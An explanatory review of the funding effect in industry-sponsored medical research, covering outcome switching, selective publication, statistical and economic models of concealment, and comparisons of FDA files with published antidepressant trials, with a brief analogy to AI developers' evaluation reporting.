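# Selective publication and outcome switching in sponsored research

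## The funding effect and the ways a sponsor can shape a result

Companies pay for much of the research on their own products, and these studies reach results or conclusions that favour the company more often than other studies of the same question do. This is called the funding effect. The sponsor is the company or body that pays for a study and usually controls its data. Most measurements of the effect come from medicine, where Sismondo (2021) counts hundreds of published comparisons in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Many researchers call the effect "funding bias" or "sponsorship bias", although it is still disputed whether bias explains it.

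Sponsored research can favour its sponsor because a company buried a failed trial or because it invented patients. Both mislead doctors, but the remedies differ. A register of every trial begun would expose the buried trial but not the invented patients, since their results could be reported on time and in the right format. The funding effect can also arise without concealment or fabrication, because the company asked an easy question or had a good drug.

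Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face similar incentives. They run or commission internal evaluations, which test a system's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, and choose which to describe in a system card, the report on a released model. Medicine offers decades of evidence on what happens to results when sponsors choose which to report, largely because outsiders can compare the published results with records held by regulators, ethics committees and courts.

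### One trial, from protocol to journal

Suppose a company wants to show that its new drug relieves knee pain. Its researchers first write a protocol, which states who will take part, what the comparison group will receive, what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse it. The measurements they promise to report before anyone has seen data are the pre-specified outcomes. The primary outcome, here pain on a 100-point scale after twelve weeks, is the one meant to decide whether the drug works. The company enters a summary of the protocol in a public registry, and doctors begin to enrol patients.

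Suppose pain then falls by 25 points on the drug and 20 on a placebo, and the changes in individual patients have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points. The effect size is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, so here it is 5/20, or 0.25. Another trial might use a ten-point scale and find a difference of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 2. Its effect size is also 0.25, so researchers can combine the two results.

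The 5-point difference could also be due to chance. By convention, a result is statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when the drug did nothing. With 50 patients in each group, chance alone would produce a difference of 5 points or more about one time in five, so the result is not significant, but with 200 in each group it would do so about one time in eighty, so the same difference is significant.

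To sell a drug in the United States, a company sends its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The regulator's file consists of the agency's reviews and the trial data it holds, including data from trials that the company never published. Some of the results also go into a journal article, which is far shorter. Jefferson (2020), in *Sponsorship bias in clinical trials*, checked the article on one trial of the influenza drug Tamiflu against the company's 8,544-page report on the same trial.

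A sponsor can tilt a trial's result before the first patient enrols by choosing what to compare the drug with, even if every number in the trial is correct. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003) describes how the maker of the antifungal drug fluconazole tested it against oral amphotericin B, which the body absorbs poorly. It also cites trials that compared anti-inflammatory painkillers at unequal doses, in most of which the sponsor's drug was given at the higher dose. In research on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, 60 per cent of industry-sponsored trials tested the new treatment against a placebo or no treatment, compared with 21 per cent of publicly funded trials. An analysis led by John Ioannidis of Stanford, as summarised by EURETINA, a society of retina specialists, found that companies also make more use of non-inferiority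 designs, which test only whether a new drug is not much worse than an old one.

Sometimes the comparator is hard to identify. Jefferson found that the registry entry for a large trial of Gardasil, Merck's vaccine against human papillomavirus, described the control injection only as "placebo". The injection contained the vaccine's aluminium adjuvant, an ingredient that stimulates the immune response, so any harm from the adjuvant would occur in both groups and not show up as a difference between them.

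A sponsor can also shape a result through the conduct of the trial. In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the drug, so their hopes don't affect the measurements. The Tamiflu trial, with 395 volunteers, was published as double-blind. When Jefferson and his colleagues read the manufacturing certificates, they found that the drug and placebo capsules had caps of different colours, which no journal editor could have discovered from the manuscript. Jefferson leaves open whether the difference was a simple mistake.

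A sponsor can also shape a result through the analysis. If forty patients quit the knee trial because the drug made them sick, an analyst who counts only those who finished will make the drug look better than one who counts everyone. Choices like this, which bias a result without fabricating data, are called questionable research practices. Others include stopping a trial as soon as the result looks good and reporting only the analyses with favorable results.

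A sponsor can shape a result through the choice of outcomes. Outcome switching means dropping, adding, promoting or demoting outcomes after the study began without saying so in the report. For example, if pain hardly differed between the groups but stiffness did, the article might present stiffness as the trial's main outcome. A sponsor can also choose a favorable outcome openly by naming a surrogate in the protocol, such as a laboratory value that stands in for what patients feel. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, studied trials in three leading medical journals and linked the difference in effect size between funders mainly to surrogate outcomes in drug trials.

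The company may not publish a study at all. Nonpublication means that a finished study's results never became public, for whatever reason. Selective publication is a stronger claim, that whether a study is published depends on its results. The evidence often supports only the claim of nonpublication. Lexchin and colleagues found that company-funded research was less likely to be published, but the two studies behind that finding had not checked whether the unpublished studies were the ones with unfavourable results. Checking this requires a full list of the studies begun, made before anyone knew the results. Selective publication and outcome switching together produce reporting bias. Where a regulator's file exists, researchers can measure how much this bias changes the reported effect. If the file gives an effect size of 0.25 for a set of trials and the journal articles on those trials give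 0.35, the effect size inflation is 0.10. Researchers have made this comparison for antidepressants, among other drugs.

A trial's conclusion can be overstated even when its results are complete and accurate. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* covers 82 industry-sponsored trials, and researchers acknowledged no uncertainty in the conclusions of 71 of them. That count has no comparison group of independently funded trials, so it does not measure how much the sponsor's money contributed.

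Fabrication means inventing data, and falsification means altering or removing data so that the record is false. Either can happen at a clinic, on a company's computer or in a contractor's office, and neither necessarily leaves a discrepancy between documents. If a doctor makes up thirty patients, the regulator's file and the journal article will agree, because both draw on the same false data. Withheld trials and unreported outcomes still exist somewhere in their true form, but with falsified data there may be no true version to find, so an investigator has to go back to hospital charts or look for statistical patterns that real patients do not produce.

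### How large the funding effect is

Lexchin and colleagues gathered 30 studies comparing company-funded drug research with other research. They pooled 18 comparisons, seven from economic analyses of drugs and the rest from clinical trials or reviews of trials. The odds of an outcome that favoured the sponsor were 4.05 times as high in the company-funded work. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 2.98 to 5.51.

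The larger and more careful estimate comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers on drugs and devices. Sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers graded the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show whether sponsored studies reported favourable harms results more or less often.

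Much of the drop from 4.05 to 1.27 comes from a change of measure. The 2003 figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a favourable result, meaning favourable studies divided by unfavourable ones. The 2017 figures are risk ratios, which compare the shares of studies that were favourable. In one of the studies that Lexchin and colleagues collected, 181 of 209 industry-funded trials (87 per cent) had positive outcomes, against 62 of 96 others (65 per cent). Those counts give a risk ratio of 1.34 and an odds ratio of about 3.5.

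Cochrane's review is still central to the debate, although its searches stopped in 2015. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, calls it the most robust evidence of the association, even though he opposes the whole idea of funding bias. More recent studies tend to cover narrower fields. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* found that studies with ties to the meat industry were 16 times more likely to report conclusions favourable to meat. Only a small proportion of its studies had such ties, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

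### Why standard quality checks miss it

Neither review found that sponsored research was of lower quality, which could have explained the funding effect because poor-quality trials exaggerate the benefits of treatment by about a third on average. Of the 13 studies of methods that Lexchin and colleagues found, none reported that company-funded research was of poorer quality, and four reported that it was better. The Cochrane review found no difference in how trials randomised patients, concealed the assignments or followed patients up. Sponsored trials were rated satisfactory on blinding 1.25 times as often as other trials.

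These checks test whether researchers ran a given comparison fairly. Suppose the knee-pain company used a computer to assign patients, sealed the assignments, made identical capsules and lost few people along the way. Its trial would score just as well if the rival drug were given at half the usual dose, two earlier trials of the company's drug were unpublished, and the article recommended that drug for everyone with a sore knee. This is why the Cochrane reviewers concluded that standard assessments cannot explain the effect. Lisa Bero, who worked on both reviews, told Medical Xpress (2017) that "we have no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases."

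Cochrane's reviewers also found no difference between sponsored and other studies on the checklist item about reporting. Independent researchers may switch outcomes about as often as companies do, or the people who scored the trials may have lacked the protocols they needed to detect switching. The pooled figures are consistent with either explanation. They do show that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies (a risk ratio of 0.83, from six papers).

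### Better drugs or biased studies

An association between funding and results does not by itself show bias. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) records Bero's definition of bias as a systematic error, a deviation from the truth. If companies fund drugs that work and drop the others early, sponsored trials will produce results that are both favorable and correct. Larger trials also reach significance more often for the same true effect, so a count of significant results favors sponsors who can afford more patients. Lexchin and colleagues answered the argument about drug selection with evidence that researchers cannot predict how trials will turn out. That seems a weak reply, because a company may hold early data that outside researchers have never seen.

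*Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (Als-Nielsen, Chen and colleagues, 2003) examined whether the conclusions of 370 trials recommended the experimental drug as the treatment of choice. They did so in 16 per cent of trials with nonprofit funding and 51 per cent of those with for-profit funding. Better drugs do not seem to fully explain the gap. After adjustment for treatment effect and other factors, the odds of a recommendation were still 5.3 times as high with for-profit funding, though the confidence interval is wide (2.0 to 14.4). Differences in adverse events did not explain the gap either.

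Roig-Loscertales goes further, arguing that industry funding as such is not a source of bias by Cochrane's own standards. Those standards require a described mechanism and experience showing that it pushes results away from the truth, and he argues that industry funding meets neither condition. He is right that one cannot judge a particular trial by its funding alone. But weak comparators and unpublished failed trials are mechanisms that researchers can describe and count, and several such mechanisms can together produce a funding effect even if none would count as one by itself.

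Roig-Loscertales also shows how easy the pooled ratios are to misuse. He recounts a proposal by the philosopher Miriam Solomon to correct a sponsored trial's result by dividing it by the odds ratio for industry bias. If a company reports that its drug is three times as likely as placebo to relieve pain, and the odds ratio is 2.05, the corrected figure would be 3/2.05, or 1.46. But the Cochrane ratios measure how often sponsored studies come out favourable, not how much each one overstates the effect. Nineteen papers did report on effect sizes, but the reviewers could not pool them.

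A sharper test compares trials of the same drug that had different funders, as Oostrom did for psychiatric drugs in work that Drug Discovery News covered. A looser test compares trials within the same meta-analysis, which reviewers have already judged similar enough to combine. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) did this with 2,725 trials. It found an overall value of 0.95, where a value below 1 means that commercially funded trials give more favorable estimates, but the interval (0.85 to 1.06) includes no difference. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) gives a preliminary value of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) from a larger project, but this comes from only one of the project's 17 datasets and is not its main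 analysis.

So the exaggeration in any one estimate is probably modest among comparable trials. The 2023 analysis also compared two groups of studies, as its researchers had planned in advance. Studies that looked only at whether the funding was commercial gave 1.06, which shows no sign of exaggeration. Those that looked at whether the funder could influence the trial gave 0.88, which means effects were about 12 per cent too large. The researchers want this difference confirmed before anyone relies on it. If it is confirmed, a sponsor's control over the design, data and report matters more than its money.

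## Theory: how true results mislead when some are left out

A sponsor that controls what gets into print can give doctors a false belief by leaving out some results, even if every published number is true. Statisticians can calculate how far the omissions move the published average from the true value. Philosophers and economists have modelled how readers form beliefs, including what they should conclude when they see no results.

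### When only significant trials appear

Suppose many teams test the same drug, whose true effect size is 0.20. Each trial has about 90 patients in each group, which gives a standard error of 0.15: chance typically pushes the result about that far above or below the truth. Only the trials in which the drug did significantly better than the comparison reach a journal. The average published estimate is then

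θ + s · φ(c − θ/s) / (1 − Φ(c − θ/s))

Here θ is the true effect, s is the standard error and c is the cut-off for significance, usually 1.96 standard errors. φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x.

Each trial's estimate equals the true effect plus s times a random draw from the bell curve. The estimate is significant if it exceeds c times s, which happens when the draw exceeds c − θ/s. The probability of this is 1 − Φ(c − θ/s). The fraction in the formula is the average of the draws that exceed c − θ/s.

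In this example θ/s is 1.33, so a draw has to exceed 0.63. The curve's height at 0.63 is 0.328 and the area to the right of that point is 0.265, which gives a ratio of 1.235. The published average is 0.20 + 0.15 × 1.235, or about 0.39, nearly twice the true effect of 0.20.

Out of a hundred such trials, about 27 would be significant, with an average estimated effect of 0.39. The other 73 would average 0.13, and all hundred together would average 0.20. If 22 of those 73 (30 per cent) were published along with the 27, the published average would fall from 0.39 to about 0.27. This assumes the 22 are chosen at random. If a sponsor chose the 22 with the most favourable results, the average would be higher.

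Combining the 27 published trials in a meta-analysis would produce a precise estimate that is still too high. Averaging removes chance errors that point in different directions, but these trials were published because their errors mostly pointed upwards.

Larger trials reduce the bias. With four times as many patients, the standard error halves, 76 per cent of trials are significant and the published average is 0.23. The most worrying case is a drug that does nothing. In trials of the original size, one in 40 would favour it significantly by chance. Those trials would average 0.35, close to the published average of 0.39 for a drug that works, although far fewer trials of the useless drug would appear.

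van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the exaggeration, as a proportion of the true effect, always falls as power rises. Power is the chance that a trial will find a significant result when the drug has a given effect. Their version of the formula keeps significant results in both directions, but here a significantly harmful result would turn up only about once in 2,000 trials. They also proved that when power is below one half, the 95 per cent confidence intervals of significant results contain the truth less than 95 per cent of the time. In the example the figure is about 91 per cent, and every interval that misses is too high.

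Medical papers look as though they have passed through a filter like this. Van Zwet and Cator took more than a million confidence intervals from papers published between 1976 and 2019 and divided each estimate by its standard error. Ratios between −2 and 2, the non-significant ones, were strikingly scarce. They also collected 732 ratios from an early step in data analysis, before researchers had screened anything for significance, and small ratios were the most common there. The scarcity doesn't prove that trials were withheld, though. Most of the million intervals came from abstracts, where authors tend to put their best comparisons, and the sample included independent as well as sponsored research.

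Readers cannot simply correct for this selection. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009) proves that no estimation method is right on average for every possible true effect once a result has been selected for its significance. Van Zwet and Cator recommend shrinking the estimate towards zero. In their simplest version, the reader multiplies it by τ²/(τ² + s²), where τ measures how widely true effects vary in the field. If τ is 0.15, the published 0.39 shrinks to 0.19, which is close to the true effect. If τ is 0.30, it shrinks only to 0.31. Readers would therefore need a good estimate of τ, but the published results they might use to estimate it have already been selected.

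### Picking one outcome from twelve

Outcome switching selects among the results of a single trial. Suppose a trial measures twelve outcomes of a drug that does nothing. Each outcome has a 5 per cent chance of reaching significance by luck. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none does is 0.95^12, or 54 per cent, so the chance of at least one significant result is 46 per cent.

Half of the significant results that arise by chance would favour the comparison group, and a sponsor has no use for those. The chance that at least one of the twelve outcomes significantly favours the drug is 1 − 0.975^12, or about 26 per cent. So roughly one in four trials of a useless drug would produce a significant benefit that the article could present as its main finding. A sponsor would gain by switching outcomes even if none were significant. With a standard error of 0.15, the best of twelve independent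 outcomes shows an effect size of 0.24 on average when the true effect on all of them is zero.

Real outcomes are seldom independent, since a patient whose knee hurts less will probably also walk further. If the twelve outcomes were perfectly correlated, they would amount to one outcome, and the chance of at least one favourable result would drop to 2.5 per cent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be about 16 per cent. The average number of lucky favourable results stays at 0.3 per trial, but correlation concentrates them in fewer trials, which often have several. This can mislead readers more, because three outcomes that agree look like corroboration when they may all reflect the same piece of luck.

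If a reader judges the trial only by the single primary outcome in its protocol, the chance falls back to 2.5 per cent, however many other outcomes the trial measured.

### A propagandist with genuine studies

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled how selective evidence affects the people who rely on it. They based the model on the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking.

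In the model, scientists compare two treatments. They know that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works a little more often, say 55 per cent of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better than A or worse by the same margin. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it on a fixed number of patients, while those who favour A produce no new evidence about B. All the scientists then share their results with their neighbours in a network and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence.

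The model also has policy makers, who run no studies. They start out doubting B, listen to some of the scientists and update their beliefs by the same rule. A propagandist, who wants the policy makers to prefer A, sees every scientist's results and shows them only the studies in which B happened to do badly.

Under Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.55/0.45, or 11/9, and each failure divides them by the same amount, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. Suppose that in one round of the model, twenty scientists each treat ten patients with B, and a policy maker listens to ten of the scientists. The average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so those ten studies contribute a surplus of about ten successes. But about five of the twenty studies will go against B by chance, with about three more failures than successes in each. The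 propagandist passes on all five, adding a surplus of about sixteen failures. The net surplus of six failures cuts the policy maker's odds on B by about 70 per cent in one round, even though every result is real and the scientists are converging on the right answer.

The simulations with these settings gave similar results. The scientists settled on B while the policy makers became convinced of A, and the effect was weaker when the policy makers listened to more scientists.

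The worked example counts some bad studies twice, because the policy maker hears of them from both a scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the general pattern remained. Removing it from the worked example would change the outcome, because the propagandist would add only about eight surplus failures, too few to outweigh the ten successes. A policy maker who listened to just five scientists would still be misled.

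Small studies matter so much because they often go wrong by chance. This is clearest in a second version of the model, where the propagandist runs studies too and publishes only those that favour A. Here is what 50 patients provide when B really works 55 per cent of the time:

| How the propagandist divides 50 patients | Chance that a study favours A | Surplus failures available to publish, on average |
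|---|---|---|
| 50 studies of one patient | 45% | 22.5 |
| 5 studies of ten patients | 26% | 4 |
| 1 study of 50 patients | 20% | 1 |

In the simulations, the propagandist always did best by splitting the data into the smallest possible pieces. No journal would publish a study of one patient, but a company gains some of the same advantage by running five modest trials instead of one large one.

The propagandist fails when studies are large, when one treatment is much better than the other, or when policy makers listen to most of the scientists. A long debate helps whichever side is already winning. A larger field helps a propagandist who uses other people's studies, because it produces more misleading results while policy makers still listen to the same few scientists. But a propagandist who runs studies then faces more competition from independent scientists.

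People can also distort evidence without intending to mislead. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random.

Weatherall and colleagues conclude that fraud is unnecessary for misleading the public, and that it is riskier and often less effective than subtler methods. The simulations support the first claim but cannot test the second, because the model gives the propagandist no option to falsify results and includes no penalty for doing so. A propagandist who could invent results would not have to wait for small studies to produce misleading ones by chance.

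The policy makers in the model also treat each study as if it had reached them at random, and never ask why everything from the propagandist supports the same conclusion.

### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists in the early 1980s assumed a much more suspicious audience. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose box may hold up to 100 apples. The seller can be vague or say nothing but cannot lie, because buyers can check the contents afterwards for free. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague and might as well state the number.

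In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Kevin Smith of Stanford illustrates the argument with students whose grades are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, the rest average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 would do better to reveal theirs. Once they do, the average among students who haven't revealed their grades falls to 2.45, and everyone above that has a reason to reveal theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain from revealing a grade.

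Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman who holds any number of facts about a product. A salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never give a report that leads buyers to value his product below what the full facts justify. If buyers are right on average, they can overvalue some products only by undervaluing others. Since no product is undervalued, none is overvalued, and hiding facts achieves nothing. If doctors reasoned like these buyers, a company would publish even a disappointing trial, because doctors would assume something worse if it didn't.

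Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, much as a journal article might have room for only one of a trial's twelve outcomes. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that each fact left out is no better than the worst one shown. The buyer avoids being misled only because he knows how many facts there were. A reader who doesn't know that the trial measured twelve outcomes can't make the same correction.

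The weak point is the assumption that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," an assumption Milgrom himself calls extreme. He suggested a model in which the number of facts is uncertain and buyers cannot check it, but did not develop one.

### When nobody knows whether a trial exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. In his model, as Smith describes it, a manager may have no information and no way to prove that. Silence can therefore mean that a manager has nothing to report, so managers with bad news can stay silent without revealing that they have it.

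Applied to drug trials, the company publishes any result above a threshold T and hides the rest. The threshold is the point at which publishing and silence leave readers with the same opinion of the drug:

T = [p · μ + (1 − p) · F(T) · m(T)] / [p + (1 − p) · F(T)]

Here p is the chance that no trial exists, and μ is the effect that readers would expect if they knew nothing else. F(T) is the share of possible results below the threshold, and m(T) is the average of those results. The right-hand side is therefore a weighted average of the effects that readers expect from an untested drug and from a drug with a hidden trial.

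Suppose readers think there is a one in four chance that the company never ran a trial, and that a trial could have given any effect size from 0 to 0.60 with equal probability. The company then publishes only results above a threshold of 0.20. A third of possible results fall below it, so the chance that the company is hiding a bad trial is also one in four (three quarters times one third). Readers expect an effect of 0.30 from an untested drug and 0.10 from a drug with a hidden trial. When they see no published result, both explanations are equally likely, so they expect the average, 0.20. A company with a result of 0.05 therefore gains by staying silent, while a company with a result of 0.25 gains by publishing.

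Companies benefit from hiding poor results even when readers have very little doubt that a trial exists. If readers put the chance that no trial exists at only 1 per cent, companies would still hide the lowest 9 per cent of results.

Readers in this model are right on average, because 0.20 is the correct estimate for silent companies taken together. But they overrate drugs with hidden bad trials and underrate untested drugs, so concealment also harms companies that have nothing to hide.

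Smith suggests that Dye's model may fit clinical trials, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has results yet. A full list of studies would remove that doubt for every trial on it. Companies might still withhold some results, because publishing has costs. If readers know that a trial was done, and publishing costs the company as much as an extra 0.05 of effect size is worth to it, the company will hide results below 0.10 in the example above, even if it has no wish to deceive. Smith thinks costs are the more likely explanation for silence wherever managers clearly have the information.

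### How readers treat silence

These economic models assume that readers know the odds and reason correctly from them. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in a laboratory game in which senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were right on average. An earlier version of the paper reports that senders disclosed less often than the theory predicts and attributes this to receivers' faulty inferences.

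So people without feedback seem to fall between Weatherall's policy makers, who suspect nothing, and Milgrom's buyers, who suspect the worst. Doctors may well be less suspicious than the receivers in the laboratory. Those receivers faced senders who had something to report, whereas a doctor reading a journal may not know that another trial exists. Doctors also rarely get the feedback that made receivers more sceptical, since nobody tells them afterwards which trials were not published.

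## Regulators' files compared with journal articles

The agency that approved a drug can usually tell which trials are missing from the journals, but a doctor who reads the journals can't. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to register its trials with the FDA before they begin, and each protocol has to state exactly how the researchers will collect and analyse the data. When the company applies for approval, it must report the results from those methods and hand over the raw data, which the agency's statisticians reanalyse. It would therefore be hard for a company to hide a failed trial or a switched outcome from the agency.

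The FDA's doctors and statisticians write reviews of each application, and the agency posts them on its website after approving the drug. Researchers can request older reviews under the Freedom of Information Act. For an approved drug, these reviews list nearly all the studies and their results. Sweden's regulator holds similar files, because companies applying there must submit all their studies, as Ahlqvist-Rastad, Melander and Beermann note in *Evidence of publication bias for antidepressant drugs*.

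### Twelve antidepressants

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files with journal articles for 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. Erick Turner, the lead author, had once reviewed drugs for the agency. The files held 74 short placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The team searched databases and reference lists for each trial, then contacted the manufacturer, and finally sent it a certified letter with a deadline. They counted a trial as unpublished only if they still found no article.

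Few of the articles named a primary outcome, so the researchers used the comparison between drug and placebo that came first in the results section, which is the one a reader would probably take as the main finding. Many reports also lacked the standard deviations needed to calculate an effect size. The researchers worked backwards from the p-value, the probability that must fall below 5 per cent for a result to be significant:

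g = t · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here g is the effect size, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients on the drug and on placebo, and t is the test statistic that corresponds to the p-value. With 75 patients in each group and a p-value of exactly 0.05, t is about 1.98 and the square root is 0.163, so the effect size is 0.32.

The FDA had judged 38 trials positive and 24 negative. The team classed the other 12 as questionable, mostly because the primary outcome was not significant but several secondary outcomes were.

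| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as positive against the FDA's view | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 36 trials that were not positive, 22 were never published, 11 were published as positive and only 3 were published as not positive. Two thirds of the clearly negative trials went unpublished, but half of the questionable ones were published as positive. That difference makes sense if authors were looking for something favourable to report, since a questionable trial often had significant secondary outcomes to put first. Nine of the 11 misleading articles left out the result for the planned primary outcome, and the other two reported it but gave more prominence to a favourable result.

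The journal articles reported 51 trials, of which 48 (94 per cent) appeared positive, whereas 51 per cent of the trials in the FDA's files were positive. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals, 32 per cent higher than the 0.31 in the files.

Both kinds of reporting bias contributed to this gap. Using the FDA's data on only the published trials, Turner and colleagues found an average effect size of 0.37. Leaving out the unpublished trials, whose average was 0.15, therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the inflation. The other 0.04 or so comes from differences between the articles and the FDA's files on the same trials. Fluoxetine (Prozac) shows the second effect alone, because it had no unpublished trials but its effect size was 14 per cent higher in the journals.

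When the researchers combined the FDA's data for each drug, all 12 beat placebo, despite the unsuccessful trials. In a trial of 150 patients, about the typical size, the measured effect must be roughly 0.32 or more to reach significance. With a true effect of 0.31, about half of such trials would fail by chance, and about half did. If journals had published only the significant trials, the average published effect would have been about 0.45 by the selection formula given earlier, not far above the actual 0.41.

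The inflation ranged from 11 to 69 per cent across the drugs, so it could also mislead a doctor choosing between them. Mirtazapine looked stronger than venlafaxine in the journals (effect size 0.57 against 0.51) but weaker in the FDA's data (0.35 against 0.40). Neither ranking is secure, because each figure compares a drug with placebo, not with the other drug.

### Four newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013 (desvenlafaxine, vilazodone, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine). The regulators' files covered 30 trials and 13,747 patients. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published as not positive, two were published as positive, and six were never published.

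Journals accurately reported 47 per cent of the unsuccessful trials of the newer drugs. For the older drugs, the 2022 paper gives 4 of 37, or 11 per cent, slightly different from the 3 of 36 in the 2008 paper. The effect size for the newer drugs was 0.24 in the files and 0.29 in the journals, an inflation of 0.05, which is half that for the older drugs. Half the trials were positive in each group of drugs, so sponsors of the newer drugs had about as large a share of disappointing results to hide.

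All the inflation came from two of the four drugs. Vilazodone had an effect size of 0.16 in the files and 0.28 in the journals, and desvenlafaxine had 0.24 in the files and 0.31 in the journals. For levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, the articles and the files agreed. A company probably decides about all of a drug's trials together, so the improvement reflects only a few independent decisions, even though the trials involved thousands of patients.

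Turner and colleagues think that new rules played a major part. In 2004 leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 law required public registration of many trials in the United States. The team's list of trials gives this explanation some support. None of the six unpublished trials had a registry number, while all 22 trials with a number were published in a journal. But five of the six unpublished trials tested vilazodone, so the pattern may have more to do with that drug than with registration. Both of the negative trials that were published as successes had registry numbers.

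Those two trials tested desvenlafaxine, one in Europe with 364 patients and the other in the United States with 350. The FDA judged both negative. They were published only in a single article, which pooled them and reported a significant benefit. Combining trials increases the chance of detecting a real effect, but pooling alone would not have produced a significant result here. When Turner and colleagues pooled the results of the planned analyses, the effect size was only 0.10, with a confidence interval of −0.08 to 0.28.

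The pooled result became significant because the article's authors also changed how they dealt with patients who dropped out. The planned method assumes that a patient who quits in the third week would have kept the same depression score until the end. The authors instead used a statistical model that draws on the scores at every visit. Either method can be defended, and *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (Ioannidis, 2008) points out that carrying the last score forward can itself exaggerate a drug's benefit. But a company that can choose its method after seeing the data has two chances of a significant result. Nobody invented any data, but the authors put the significant result in the abstract and at the start of the results section, and did not mention until the fifth page of that section that each trial had failed on its own.

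The 2022 paper also contains a more flattering estimate, which deserves little weight. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the effect size was 0.33 in both the files and the journals, so the inflation was about zero. But the FDA approves doses that did well in trials, and counting only those removes many of the failures. This analysis could hardly have found any inflation, because according to the paper's list of doses, it leaves out all eight of the unpublished or misreported trials.

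The FDA approved the newest drug in the study in 2013, so the trials are now more than ten years old. When the team wrote, the agency had approved no later antidepressant for use on its own, so they could not check whether reporting had improved further.

### Other drugs and other regulators

Melander, Ahlqvist-Rastad and colleagues in Sweden had found a similar pattern before Turner's first study. *Evidence b(i)ased medicine* (2003) compared 42 trials in the Swedish regulator's files with the published articles. The trials tested five selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the class of antidepressants that includes Prozac. Nineteen of the 21 positive trials appeared in an article of their own, compared with six of the 21 negative ones, according to the summary in *Randomised trials in context*.

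The Swedish team also found that 21 of the 42 trials contributed to at least two publications each. The articles that pooled several trials did not refer to one another, so a reader could easily have mistaken repeated results from the same patients for new evidence. In the model by Weatherall and colleagues, this kind of double counting strengthened the propagandist. Companies also tended to publish a different analysis from the one they filed. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* cites a review of antidepressant trials in which most published analyses left out patients who had dropped out, while the analyses that companies had to give the regulator included them.

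Antidepressants could be unusual, so a broader sample is a better guide to medicine as a whole. *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* (Rising, Bacchetti and Bero, 2008) covers all the drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved in 2001 and 2002, except those later withdrawn from sale. The 33 applications contained 164 efficacy trials, of which 128 (78 per cent) had appeared in journals about five years after approval. The odds of publication were 4.7 times as high for trials with favourable primary outcomes, after adjusting for whether the comparison was a placebo or another drug. The confidence interval is wide (1.33 to 17.1), so the size of that difference is very uncertain.

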